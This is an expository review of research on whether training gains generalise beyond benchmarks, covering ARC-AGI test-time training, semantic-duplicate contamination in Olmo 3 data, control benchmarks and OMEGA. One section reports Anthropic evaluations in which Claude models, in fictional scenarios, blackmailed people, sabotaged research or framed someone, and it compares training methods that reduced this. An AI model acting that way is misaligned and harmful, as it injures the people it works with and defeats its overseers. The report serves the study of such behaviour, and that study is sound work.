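This training is within the rules, because every solver receives the example pairs and the real answer stays hidden. But the model has already trained on examples of the rule when it answers, so a good score shows that it can learn a new rule from a few examples and their copies, not necessarily that its earlier training had prepared it for that rule.

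Akyürek and colleagues tested the parts of the method on 80 public puzzles, using a one-billion-parameter Llama model they had already fine-tuned on artificial puzzles.

| Training on the test puzzle's examples | Puzzles solved, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| Full method | 29 |
| Without transformed copies | 13 |
| Each example pair alone, without the others as context | 18 |
| One adapter shared by all the puzzles | 22 |

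Training on transformed copies more than doubled the number of puzzles solved. But the copies also increased the amount of training, since a puzzle with three pairs has only six exercises without them. The improvement could therefore come from variety, more practice, or both.

The model solved fewer puzzles with the shared adapter, even though that adapter trained on the examples from all of them. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that the puzzles look so alike that learning one rule interferes with learning another. Sharing an adapter did improve results on a collection of language tasks, where written instructions clearly distinguish the tasks.

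With an eight-billion-weight Llama model, test-time training and voting together raised the score on all 400 public evaluation puzzles from 18.3 to 47.1 percent. Combining this method with another team's model and program-writing system raised the score to 61.9 percent, about the average for people, but the combined system scored only 47.5 percent on hidden puzzles. The hidden puzzles may be harder. The public score may also be too high, because the researchers had tuned their settings on 80 of the public puzzles and Llama could have seen some of them during its original training.

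More variety in the earlier fine-tuning did not always help. Akyürek and colleagues used GPT-4 models to write 6,426 programs that generate new kinds of puzzle, but their model did better after test-time training when they left these puzzles out of the earlier fine-tuning. The researchers could not find a simple rule behind some of the puzzles, so poor quality may have cancelled out any benefit from the new rules.

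### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025, the Singapore company Sapient released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a network with only 27 million weights that scored 41 percent on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Two months later, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, published its own tests in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. On hidden puzzles, HRM scored 32 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 2 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set from 2025.

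HRM also trained on the example pairs of the 400 evaluation puzzles it was tested on, along with the 400 public training puzzles and 160 puzzles from a related collection. During training, the network receives one pair at a time, with a code that identifies the puzzle and the transformation. At test time it receives the code and the new input but no examples, so it can solve a puzzle only if it has already learned to associate the rule with the code.

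ARC Prize found that 300 transformed copies per puzzle gave nearly the same score as the 1,000 Sapient used. With 30 copies, the score was within 4 percent of the maximum, a gap of less than 2 points, or up to 4 if the figure refers to percentage points. Using fewer copies in the final vote lowered the score less than using fewer in training.

ARC Prize then trained HRM only on the example pairs of the evaluation puzzles, without the 560 other puzzles. The score fell from 41 to 31 percent. ARC Prize concluded that HRM mostly memorises solutions to the puzzles in the test, and that practice on other puzzles adds little. But the network still trained on 400 puzzles at once, so what it learned from one could have helped with others. ARC Prize acknowledged this and guessed that HRM would score about 21 percent if it trained on each puzzle separately.

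### The Tiny Recursive Model

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) simplified HRM into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) in *Less is More*. With 7 million weights, TRM scored 44.6 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-2. It used 1,000 transformed copies of each puzzle for both training and voting, and it too trained on the test puzzles' example pairs.

Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, examined a public version of TRM that scored 40.0 percent with one final answer per puzzle. The network scored 29.25 percent when it answered only the original version of each puzzle, without voting across transformed copies. Voting therefore accounted for 43 of the 160 puzzles it solved. In a comparison that removed the copies from both training and answering, all 43 would have counted as a benefit of training.

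When Roye-Azar and colleagues gave the network the wrong identifying code, its score fell to zero. This version of TRM cannot attempt a puzzle unless that puzzle's examples were in its training data. They also trained new networks with and without transformed copies, but stopped after 0.3 percent of the usual training, which is too early to show whether the copies help. At that point, neither network could solve even 1 percent of the puzzles on its first answer.

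### More copies or more practice?

Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026), in *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, separated the number of copies from the amount of practice. They define the amount of practice as

*B* = *D* × *V* × *P*,

where *D* is the number of example pairs, *V* is the number of versions of each pair and *P* is how often the network sees each version. A puzzle with three pairs and 50 copies has 51 versions, counting the original. If the network sees each version 100 times, *B* is 15,300. With 1,000 copies and the same *B*, the network sees each version only about five times.

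The experiments used TRM and VARC, an 18-million-weight network that treats the grids as images. Unlike the original TRM, these networks were not trained on any test puzzles beforehand. Each then trained on one test puzzle at a time and started afresh for the next. In the table, short training means 15,300 presentations for a puzzle with three pairs, and long training means 300,300. The scores are percentages of the 400 public evaluation puzzles.

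| Network | Short, 50 copies | Short, 1,000 copies | Long, 50 copies | Long, 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRM, no earlier training | 2.4 | 1.9 | 10.4 | 19.6 |
| TRM, trained first on other puzzles | 29.0 | 31.4 | 33.4 | 37.5 |
| VARC, no earlier training | 26.1 | 16.1 | 34.4 | 35.5 |
| VARC, trained first on other puzzles | 34.3 | 33.1 | 40.0 | 36.8 |

Longer training helped in every case, while the effect of extra copies depended on the network and the length of training. For TRM without earlier training, going from 50 to 1,000 copies nearly doubled the score after long training but made no difference after short training. After short training, the extra copies lowered VARC's score by 10 points, presumably because it trained on each copy too few times. After long training, they raised its score by about 1 point, which is only four or five puzzles. Each score comes from a single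 run, so differences that small mean little.

The number of copies beyond which more stop helping therefore differs between models. For HRM, the benefit had nearly levelled off by 300 copies. VARC gained little or nothing beyond 50, while TRM could still benefit from more than 50 if trained for long enough. A developer who adds copies without lengthening the training could easily conclude that the extra copies are useless.

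The table also measures transfer between puzzles better than ARC Prize's experiment did. Without earlier training, TRM's best score was 19.6 percent, close to the 21 percent that ARC Prize had guessed for HRM. Training first on the 400 public training puzzles, which included none of the test puzzles, raised it to 37.5 percent. Practice on other puzzles had made TRM much better at learning a new rule from a few examples, and this benefit is too large to call limited. VARC's best score rose only from 35.5 to 40.0 percent, so the benefit varies greatly between networks.

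More copies of those other puzzles did not reliably increase this transfer. When Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck used 1,000 copies instead of 50 in the earlier training, VARC did worse in all eight comparisons and TRM did slightly better in five of eight. Dozens of copies are apparently enough to stop a network from relying on a puzzle's colours or orientation, and further copies seem to add nothing new.

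New examples of a rule seem to be more useful. The RE-ARC collection has a program for each ARC-AGI-1 training puzzle that generates new pairs. For the falling squares, such a program could change the size of the grid and the number and position of the squares. VARC's developers trained it on about 400,000 of these pairs and reported a score of 54.5 percent. The best score in Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck's experiments, which left out RE-ARC, was 40.0 percent. The amount and schedule of training also differed, so the new examples may not account for the whole gap. *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning* (2026) extended the idea to ARC-AGI-2 by having a coding agent write generators for its 1,000 training puzzles. The generated examples improved the system's ARC-AGI-2 score more than any other component did.

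### The strongest models in late 2026

The small networks score far below current language models. On ARC-AGI-2, OpenAI's o3 scored 3 percent in May 2025, according to Chollet and colleagues in *ARC-AGI-2*. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent in November 2026, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

Systems that run offline on limited hardware have improved almost as much. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of that year's competition scored 91.25 percent on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, up from 24.03 percent for the 2025 winner, which relied on test-time training and transformed copies. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a different approach that scored 87.22 percent on the competition's public leaderboard. Several copies of a language model write programs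 that might produce the right grids, test them on the example pairs and revise the answers. Writing programs makes the rule explicit, whereas test-time training stores it in the weights.

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces the example pairs with small games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the player sees a 64 by 64 grid and a list of permitted actions, but no rules or goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people who are new to the game. The best verified score for a leading model on the hidden games was 0.51 percent in March and 7.78 percent in July.

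In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup and 100 percent with one adapted to OpenAI's models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September about the previous version, explains how the two setups differ. In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories.

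ARC Prize keeps the games in its official test off the internet, so these scores are strong evidence that the model can work out unfamiliar rules. They do not show how it acquired this ability, and OpenAI has not published the training data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the previous version's training in general terms, as pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment work. GPT-6.2 Astra may have trained on millions of transformed grid puzzles, on thousands of artificial games or on very little of either. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the previous version impressive but complained that scientists know little about how it works.

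The rise from 3 to 95.8 percent also does not establish whether more varied training data helps, because o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra differ in far more than the variety of their training data. Scores can even change greatly without further training. GPT-6.2 Astra gained about 30 points on ARC-AGI-3 from the change of setup alone. Zeng and colleagues raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13 to 95 percent without changing the model's weights. They had it write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened, and use it to plan.

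To measure how much varied training contributes, OpenAI would have to train two models that differ only in whether their data include varied puzzles, then test both on hidden puzzles. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck could make such comparisons because their networks were small enough to train from scratch many times. Even so, their main results took about 4,900 hours of computing on A100 chips.

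## Checking whether a gain reaches beyond the benchmark

Every ARC puzzle has its own rule, so a model cannot solve a new one just by knowing the old ones. In most other benchmarks, the problems often come from the same few writers or the same computer program, so a model can get better at that style of problem without getting better at anything else.

A researcher can check for this by splitting a benchmark in half at random and training a model on versions of the items in one half. They then test the model on the original items in that half, on the held-out half and on a control benchmark by other writers, and compare the scores with those from before training. Suppose the training half contains the uniform problem and the held-out half contains a problem about a bakery. A model that has memorised the uniform problem will improve only on the training half. If it has learned how these writers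 construct problems, it will also do better on the bakery problem. If it has learned to reason about quantities, it should improve on the control benchmark too.

| Trained half | Held-out half | Control benchmark | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Same | Same | The model memorised particular items |
| Better | Better | Same | It learned something specific to the benchmark |
| Better | Better | Better | It learned something that applies more widely |

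In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) use *shallow generalization* to mean a gain that reaches the held-out items but not related benchmarks. Whether a gain counts as shallow therefore depends heavily on which related benchmarks are used as the control.

### MuggleMath

*MuggleMath* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), an early study of this kind, used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write five new questions for each of the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K. In one original problem, Weng babysits for 50 minutes at $12 an hour, so she earns $10. The new questions change this problem as follows.

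| Kind of change | New question | Answer in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| New numbers | She earns 15 dollars an hour and works 3 hours 45 minutes every day for a week. What does she earn? | 393.75 |
| Fractions or percentages | Her hourly pay rises by 20 percent after the first three hours, and she works five. What does she earn? | 64.80 |
| Several concepts | She works three hours and gets 75 percent of her pay at once. How much does she get now, and how much later? | 27 and 9 |
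| A condition | She gets a 5-dollar bonus at weekends and works two hours on a Sunday. What does she earn? | 29 |
| More complexity | She earns 12 dollars an hour on weekdays and 15 at weekends, and works two hours on Tuesday and three on Saturday. What does she earn? | 69 |

GPT-4 wrote most of the new answers. Li and colleagues estimated their accuracy by checking how often repeated attempts agreed. By this rough measure, 87 percent of answers were right when only the numbers in a question had changed, compared with 62 percent for the most complex questions.

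LLaMA-2-7B solved 41.6 percent of the GSM8K test problems after fine-tuning on the original training set. Adding about 30,000 of the new questions raised this to 57.0 percent, and adding three such sets raised it to 66.3 percent. The best result, 69.8 percent, came from a model that also trained on several solutions per question and on similar variations of MATH problems. All five kinds of change helped, and by similar amounts when the amount of data was equal.

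The model solved 62.8 percent of the problems on a copy of GSM8K with different numbers, so it had not simply memorised the original numbers. A model trained only on the original questions solved 30.1 percent.

The added questions barely improved performance on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. LLaMA-2-7B solved 5.8 percent of a sample of 500 after fine-tuning on MATH alone, and 6.0 percent when it trained on the original GSM8K problems first. When that earlier training also included the added questions, it solved between 5.6 and 8.4 percent, with no steady rise as the number of questions grew. Training on GSM8K first raised the 13-billion-weight version's score from 6.0 to 9.4 percent, but including the added questions did not improve it further.

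Li and colleagues attribute this to how much the two collections differ. They mapped LLaMA-2-7B's internal representation of each problem and found that the new questions fell in the same region as the original GSM8K problems, while most of MATH lay elsewhere. MATH problems are also harder, need more mathematical knowledge and have solutions in a different style. Li and colleagues point out that people will still find high-school mathematics difficult however much elementary arithmetic they practise. They recommend starting from a wider range of original questions instead of writing more variations on a narrow range.

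This explanation is sensible, but MATH is a poor control because it tests different skills and is far too hard for a model that solves 6 percent of it. The gain did carry over to easier collections of word problems, which are a fairer test. Adding the new questions to the original GSM8K problems during fine-tuning raised accuracy from 31.9 to 70.9 percent on SVAMP, from 47.4 to 69.5 percent on ASDiv and from 27.8 to 35.6 percent on TabMWP, a set of problems with tables.

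Li and colleagues suggest that these collections are so similar to GSM8K that they hardly count as a different kind of problem. But different people built SVAMP to expose models that ignore the question, so a gain of 39 points there is good evidence that the model learned more than the habits of GSM8K's writers. The training passes the check with SVAMP as the control but fails it with MATH, so the model probably got better at elementary word problems in general without getting better at competition mathematics.

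Some of the gain did not depend on correct solutions. Li and colleagues collected 20,500 questions on which repeated attempts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 disagreed, and fine-tuned the model that had scored 41.6 percent on the minority answers. Its accuracy rose to 46.1 percent, compared with 58.7 percent when it trained on the majority answers. The wrong solutions may have contained many correct steps, or the model may have benefited from more practice writing out its work. A stronger model, which started at 68.4 percent, fell to 54.7 percent after training on the same wrong answers.

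### Duplicates that nobody intended

Li and colleagues knew which questions they had added, but most large training sets contain versions of test problems that nobody added on purpose. Developers usually look for runs of words that match a test item and delete what they find. This misses semantic duplicates, which have the same meaning but different wording.

For example, one problem in MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks, is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a string. In 100100, the best stretch is 00100, with four 0s and one 1, so the answer is 3. The published training data of the language model Olmo 3 includes a request for a program that finds the largest sum of any run of neighbouring numbers in a list. If each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, the two tasks are the same, so a model that has learned to solve the second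 only needs to make this substitution to solve the first.

Two problems that need the same algorithm but have different statements are structural analogues, like the fortress and tumour problems. Spiesberger and colleagues found that such analogues made up 43 percent of a sample of MBPP duplicates and 63 percent of the duplicates for CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems. People who run benchmarks treat these items as contamination, but they are the right training material for a model meant to learn by analogy.

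The search for duplicates had three steps.

1. A language model converted each test item and each training text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content would have similar lists. The training texts were a 1 percent sample of Olmo 3's general text and all the data from its later training stages.
2. For each test item in MBPP and CodeForces, the researchers took the closest 0.1 percent of texts in each dataset and selected 100 of them.
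3. Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each selected text was a semantic duplicate, and Gemini 3 Pro checked the ones it had flagged.

Every MBPP problem had at least one duplicate, as did 76 percent of the CodeForces problems. The true figure for CodeForces is probably higher, because the search covered only part of the data and the judge missed more duplicates than it wrongly reported. Standard filters would have removed very few of these duplicates. The best single filter caught 6.5 percent of the CodeForces duplicates, and all the filters together caught 11 percent of the CodeForces duplicates and less than 1 percent of the MBPP duplicates.

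The researchers also found that Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data contained exact copies of about half the test items in ZebraLogic, a benchmark on which the model's developers had reported a score. The developers have since corrected this.

### Three benchmarks, three outcomes

Spiesberger and colleagues then deliberately added duplicates to the training data. They split three benchmarks in half and fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct on exact copies or rewritten versions of one half, with worked solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5. The control benchmarks were TrueDetective for MuSR, ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic and HumanEval for MBPP. The table gives the main results in percent.

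| Benchmark | Added training | Trained half | Held-out half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR | Rewrites | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic | None | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Paraphrases | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| ZebraLogic | Three changes at once | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
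| MBPP | None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP | Rewrites | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

The MuSR problems are murder mysteries with two suspects. A program generates each story from an outline of the suspects' means, motives and opportunities. For the rewrites in the table, the researchers changed every detail about the innocent suspect that did not affect the solution, then had GPT-4 write a new story. Two kinds of rewrite that changed less gave nearly the same result.

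Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, even when the model trained on exact copies, so it had learned something about MuSR mysteries in general and not just the names of particular murderers. It may have learned how the program plants clues, which would be useless elsewhere. It may also have learned Claude's way of working through the evidence, which could help with other mysteries. Some evidence supports the second possibility. Models trained on solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, which scores 91.6 percent on these mysteries, reached about 86 or 87 percent. Models trained on solutions by GPT-4.1 mini, which scores 84.0 percent, reached only about 82 percent.

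TrueDetective, another collection of mysteries, ought to distinguish between these explanations, but it was too hard for Olmo 3, which scored 28 percent before the extra training. Random guessing gives about 24 percent.

ZebraLogic consists of logic-grid puzzles, in which clues determine, for instance, who lives in each house and what they drink. Training on exact copies improved accuracy on both halves, but training on rewrites gave almost no benefit. The researchers paraphrased the puzzles, shuffled their clues and replaced their categories (such as colours with shapes). Combining all three changes lowered accuracy by more than 8 points on both halves. Spiesberger and colleagues tentatively suggest that the changes moved the puzzles and their worked solutions too far from the test. Faulty rewrites are another possible cause, since a single wrong clue can leave a puzzle with no solution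 and each added step could introduce one.

The ZebraLogic results are hard to interpret because Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of the test, so many of the "held-out" items were not new to it. ARC-Challenge is also an odd control for logic grids because it contains science questions.

On MBPP, training on exact copies mostly led to memorisation. Accuracy rose by 17 points on the trained half and by 2 on the held-out half, and it fell by 6 on HumanEval. The rewrites combined a paraphrase of each task with a different working solution. They helped less on the trained half but raised accuracy by 7 points on the held-out half and by 12 on HumanEval (about 19 problems). By the definition above, these wider gains were not shallow generalization.

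The gain on HumanEval is a little over twice its standard error, so it is probably real, although it comes from one training run. It may show that models learn more from seeing different ways to write a program than from seeing one way repeatedly. But HumanEval and MBPP both test common, simple functions, and some MBPP tasks may be semantic duplicates of HumanEval tasks, so the control may be less independent than it looks.

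Even so, HumanEval was the best of the three controls, because it tests the same ability as MBPP and Olmo 3 could solve about half of it. It was also the only control on which the score clearly rose. The argument that gains don't extend beyond a benchmark therefore depends mainly on MuSR, whose control was nearly impossible for the model. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that their flat control scores are only weak evidence against transfer.

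### Similar texts that are not duplicates

Spiesberger and colleagues tested whether practice on similar material could explain the gains, even if the material shared no solution with the test. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on the texts in its own training data that were closest to each benchmark without being duplicates. Accuracy on MuSR went from 66.0 percent to 65.3 or 68.6 percent, depending on the source of the texts. It rose only from 46.4 to 48.8 percent on MBPP and fell from 36.9 to 22.9 percent on ZebraLogic. The researchers conclude that a similar topic is not enough and that the duplicates caused the gains.

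For MuSR, however, the highest similarity score among the "similar" texts was only about 0.4 out of a maximum of 1, and a manual search found nothing like a MuSR mystery among them. Most of the closest texts for ZebraLogic were logic grids far easier than those in the test. Neither comparison shows what happens when a model is trained on problems of the same type and difficulty but with different solutions.

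None of the training stories was a version of a mystery in the held-out half of MuSR, yet accuracy on those mysteries rose by more than 20 points. Accuracy on a test item can evidently improve without a duplicate of that item in the training data, as long as the data contains enough problems made in the same way. Deleting every duplicate of a benchmark's items would therefore not fully protect the benchmark if a developer had also added thousands of new problems generated by the program that produced it.

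### A more realistic dose

Fine-tuning only on versions of a benchmark is an extreme case, so the researchers also tried mixing them with ordinary data. They estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 of Olmo 3's training examples are duplicates of any given MBPP problem. To match this rate, they took 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples and replaced 500 of them with four rewrites of each of 125 MuSR mysteries. Another version used four exact copies of each mystery instead. The table gives accuracy after ten passes through the data on the 125 held-out mysteries, for which guessing would give 50 percent.

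| Model | Before training | Ordinary data only | With rewrites | With exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 49.8 | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.2 | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

All three models scored 10 or 11 points higher when trained with the rewrites than with ordinary data alone. Olmo's gain is less impressive than it sounds, because part of the final gap arose when the model trained on ordinary data got worse. Halfway through training, the two versions of Olmo scored the same.

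The last two columns are the most useful for deciding whether to write variations, because they compare rewrites with exact copies using the same amount of data. The rewrites seem to have helped Olmo more than the copies did, but the difference is not statistically significant. The two Qwen models did about equally well with either, although after five passes Qwen3.5 did better with exact copies, at 73.6 percent compared with 69.0. Perhaps 125 different mysteries already contain most of the variety that matters, so three more versions of each add little.

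On the trained half, however, the Qwen models scored 99 and 100 percent after training on exact copies, but only 74 and 78 percent after training on rewrites. A researcher who tested only those items would have concluded that exact copies were far better training data.

It is debatable whether the experiment used a realistic number of duplicates. The duplication rate came from simple Python tasks, which are common on the web, while the search found no natural duplicates of MuSR. A held-out mystery has no versions in the training data, so what matters for it is the total number of mysteries, which made up 5 percent of the examples. The experiment shows what could happen to a benchmark whose problems are as common as MBPP's, but not that ordinary training data has inflated MuSR scores by 10 points.

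### Better controls

Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting every benchmark alongside a control from the same field on which the model scores well above chance. To tell whether two benchmarks test the same ability, *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) suggests estimating the ability of many models from each benchmark and checking whether the estimates correlate. The estimates from most of the ten benchmarks it compared correlated strongly. The exception was BoolQ, whose yes-or-no questions make its scores noisy.

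A strong correlation between scores on two benchmarks is a useful minimum requirement, but it doesn't guarantee that training on one will help with the other. Larger models tend to be better at nearly everything, so even scores for unrelated skills rise together. In Li and colleagues' comparison of models, those with high scores on GSM8K generally had high scores on MATH too, yet training on variations of GSM8K barely improved MATH scores.

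Testing on many outside benchmarks makes the result depend less on the choice of any one. *Trace* (2026) trained models on computer-generated visual puzzles and tested them on 24 outside benchmarks. The average score rose for models with 3 and 7 billion weights, and visual mathematics improved most, by 7.4 and 5.7 points respectively. But the smaller model got slightly worse on three benchmarks where the larger one improved. On one of these, EvoChart, the smaller model lost 1.7 points and the larger one gained 7.8. A study that tested only on EvoChart could have concluded either that the training helps on outside benchmarks or that it doesn't, depending on the size of the model.

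Controls that appear after the training data are especially useful, because nobody could have written the data to match them. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, used four such controls. They used reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion weights, on 1,700 programming tasks written by experts. Some tasks required changing an existing program, and others required producing a result by typing commands in a working computer system. Hidden tests checked each requirement, and the model received no reward for a change that broke something that had worked before.

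The model improved on all six outside benchmarks. On DeepSWE, which asks for new features in existing programs, its score rose from 31.0 to 43.4 percent. On SWE-Marathon, where one task can take an AI system hours, it solved 5 of 20 tasks, up from 1. The gain remained statistically significant when the researchers counted only benchmarks released after they had collected the training tasks.

Mehta and colleagues also compared attempts from before and after training. The original model's failures on DeepSWE were mostly near misses, and half of them passed at least 86 percent of the tests for the requested feature. The model would leave out a requirement or break an existing function. On the tasks that the trained model newly solved, it tended to check the whole specification and avoid breaking code that already worked. These habits apply to almost any programming job, which may be why the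 gain carried over so widely.

This is stronger evidence of broad transfer than anything in the Olmo experiments, but it does not isolate the effect of variety. The study had no comparison model trained on fewer kinds of task or on 1,700 versions of a few tasks. All six benchmarks involve programming, and the researchers work for Surge AI, which built the training tasks.

### Training good behaviour

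The same check matters when the aim is to change how a model behaves. Anthropic tests its Claude models in fictional situations where an AI could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved badly in 22 percent of these tests. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of reducing that figure.

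Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in situations very similar to those in the test reduced misbehaviour only to 15 percent. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for its choice, misbehaviour fell to 3 percent, and with nearly three times as much data, to about 1 percent. However, training on situations like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour on a separate set of automated audits, which served as the control benchmark and covered a wider range of conduct.

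In a different set of examples, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and the AI gives a careful answer. The AI itself faces no temptation and has no tools. Training on 3 million tokens (short pieces of text) of these examples reduced misbehaviour in the original tests about as much as training on 85 million tokens of the earlier ones, and the resulting model did better on the audits.

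Training on material less similar to the test also helped. The researchers trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave and why, and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. None of it was about blackmail in particular, but in another experiment, training on a large set of this material reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

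The quality of the reasoning in the advice examples evidently mattered a great deal, so the result does not show that training data works better simply because it is further from the test. The examples went through several rounds of editing, and in the last one Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19 percent, hardly better than before training. The advice examples may have transferred because they taught principles that apply in both settings, but Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully understand why their methods work.

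Training on cases like those in the test can raise the score while making the test less able to detect a problem that may remain. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the original evaluation. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were trained on similar situations, so their scores are weaker evidence than those of later models, which were not. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

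### Is covering the common forms enough?

Whether a gain extends to new kinds of problem may not matter much in practice. If developers can train a model on every common kind, users will rarely ask for anything else and will not care whether the model could handle an unfamiliar one. Spiesberger and colleagues raise this objection to their own work and accept that it has force.

They reply that a developer who takes this approach should disclose it, because people usually read a benchmark score as a measure of performance on problems the model has not trained on. They add that even a model that handles everything between its training examples perfectly may be unable to handle what lies outside them.

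How much these replies matter depends on what the model is for. A company building a tutor for elementary-school arithmetic would have good reason to be pleased with MuggleMath's improvement from 42 to 70 percent, and could ignore its results on competition problems. It should still test the tutor on questions from real pupils, since their wording may differ from GSM8K's in ways nobody anticipated. Someone using the same score to predict the model's performance in a physics course needs a control benchmark in physics.

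Coverage is a much weaker strategy for behaviour, because the situations in which an AI might do serious harm are rare and hard to list in advance. Sonnet 4.5's record also shows that a model can behave well in the listed situations and still behave badly in others.

The experiments that found shallow generalization used models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The strongest models of late 2026 can do more than repeat familiar forms, as GPT-6.2 Astra did on the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games. But their training data is far larger than Olmo 3's and probably contains more semantic duplicates, as Spiesberger and colleagues note. Outsiders cannot search that data as they can Olmo 3's, so they can only test the models on new benchmarks. Those benchmarks stop being new once their problems, or similar ones, enter the next training set.

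## Testing for combined skills and new methods

When a gain does not carry over to a control benchmark, as MuggleMath's did not to MATH, the score alone is not enough to explain why. The new problems may take more steps, like the uniform order from three schools. They may combine methods learned separately, like the discount problem, or need a method that the training did not include, like the boxes of shirts. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests these three possibilities separately in competition mathematics.

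### The design of OMEGA

OMEGA has 40 problem generators in six areas, including algebra, geometry and logic puzzles. Each generator is a program that fills in a template, computes the answer and can make the problem easier or harder. The table gives one example of each kind of test.

| Test | Training problems | Test problem |
|---|---|---|
| Harder instances | Count the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of a regular octagon | Do the same for a regular 12-sided polygon |
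| Combined skills | Find the greatest common divisor of 21,385 and 2,961. Separately, find the real roots of a cubic polynomial | Find the greatest common divisor of *x*⁵ + *x*³ − *x*² − 1 and *x*⁴ − 3*x*² − 4 |
| New method | Count the five-letter words that use at most three Cs, two As and two Ts | Count the *n*-letter words that use at most *n* − 1 each of C, A and B |

In the last row, the training problem can be solved by listing cases, one for each possible number of Cs. This becomes unmanageable when *n* can be any number. It is easier to count all 3ⁿ possible words and subtract the three that use only one letter, which gives 3ⁿ − 3.

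The polynomials in the second row factor into (*x*² + 1)(*x*³ − 1) and (*x*² + 1)(*x*² − 4), so the answer is *x*² + 1, which has no real roots. A model that only joined its two trained skills would find the root 1 for one polynomial and the roots 2 and −2 for the other, and answer that they have no common factor. Some of OMEGA's combined problems therefore need more than the two skills in the training data.

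For each test, Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 2024 model, with GRPO on 1,000 problems from the two easiest levels. For the combined-skills test, two generators each supplied half of the problems.

### What the training improved

The harder instances came from level 3, just above the training levels. On logic puzzles, accuracy rose by 61 points on the trained levels and by 53 on level 3. On geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. For greatest common divisors, accuracy on level 3 rose only from 6 to 10 percent. Extending the training to level 4 did not help with level 5, where accuracy stayed at 3 percent.

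A model can fail on a harder instance even when it has the method. Sun and colleagues examined wrong solutions by a much stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, to problems about the rank of a matrix (the largest number of rows that can be chosen so that none is a combination of the others). As the matrices grew, the share of the model's reasoning that contained calculation fell from about 65 percent to below 40 percent, and guesses took up more of the text. The remaining calculations became more accurate, so the model could still do the arithmetic.

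Training improved combined skills little in most tests, and not at all for greatest common divisors and polynomial roots. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model mastered the separate skills but could not integrate them. That conclusion does not fit every pair, because we cannot tell whether a model can combine two skills if it still fails at one of them most of the time. One test combined rotating polygons with matching patterns in strings. Training raised accuracy from 13 to about 83 percent on the polygons, but only from 6 to 22 percent on the patterns. If a problem needed both skills and the errors were independent, the model would solve about 18 percent (0.83 × 0.22). It solved 20 percent, up from 5 before training. The 18 percent estimate is rough, because the test asked for the number of rectangles in a polygon, which only loosely resembles either skill.

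The choice of training skills also mattered. When the researchers trained on greatest common divisors and linear equations instead, final accuracy on the same combined test was 2 percent. But each combined test had only 20 to 50 problems, so a 15-point gain means three to eight more problems solved.

On problems that needed a new method, accuracy after training was close to zero in most cases. Accuracy on one set rose by 10 points, but the model's solutions still used the old method, which worked because those variants were simple enough.

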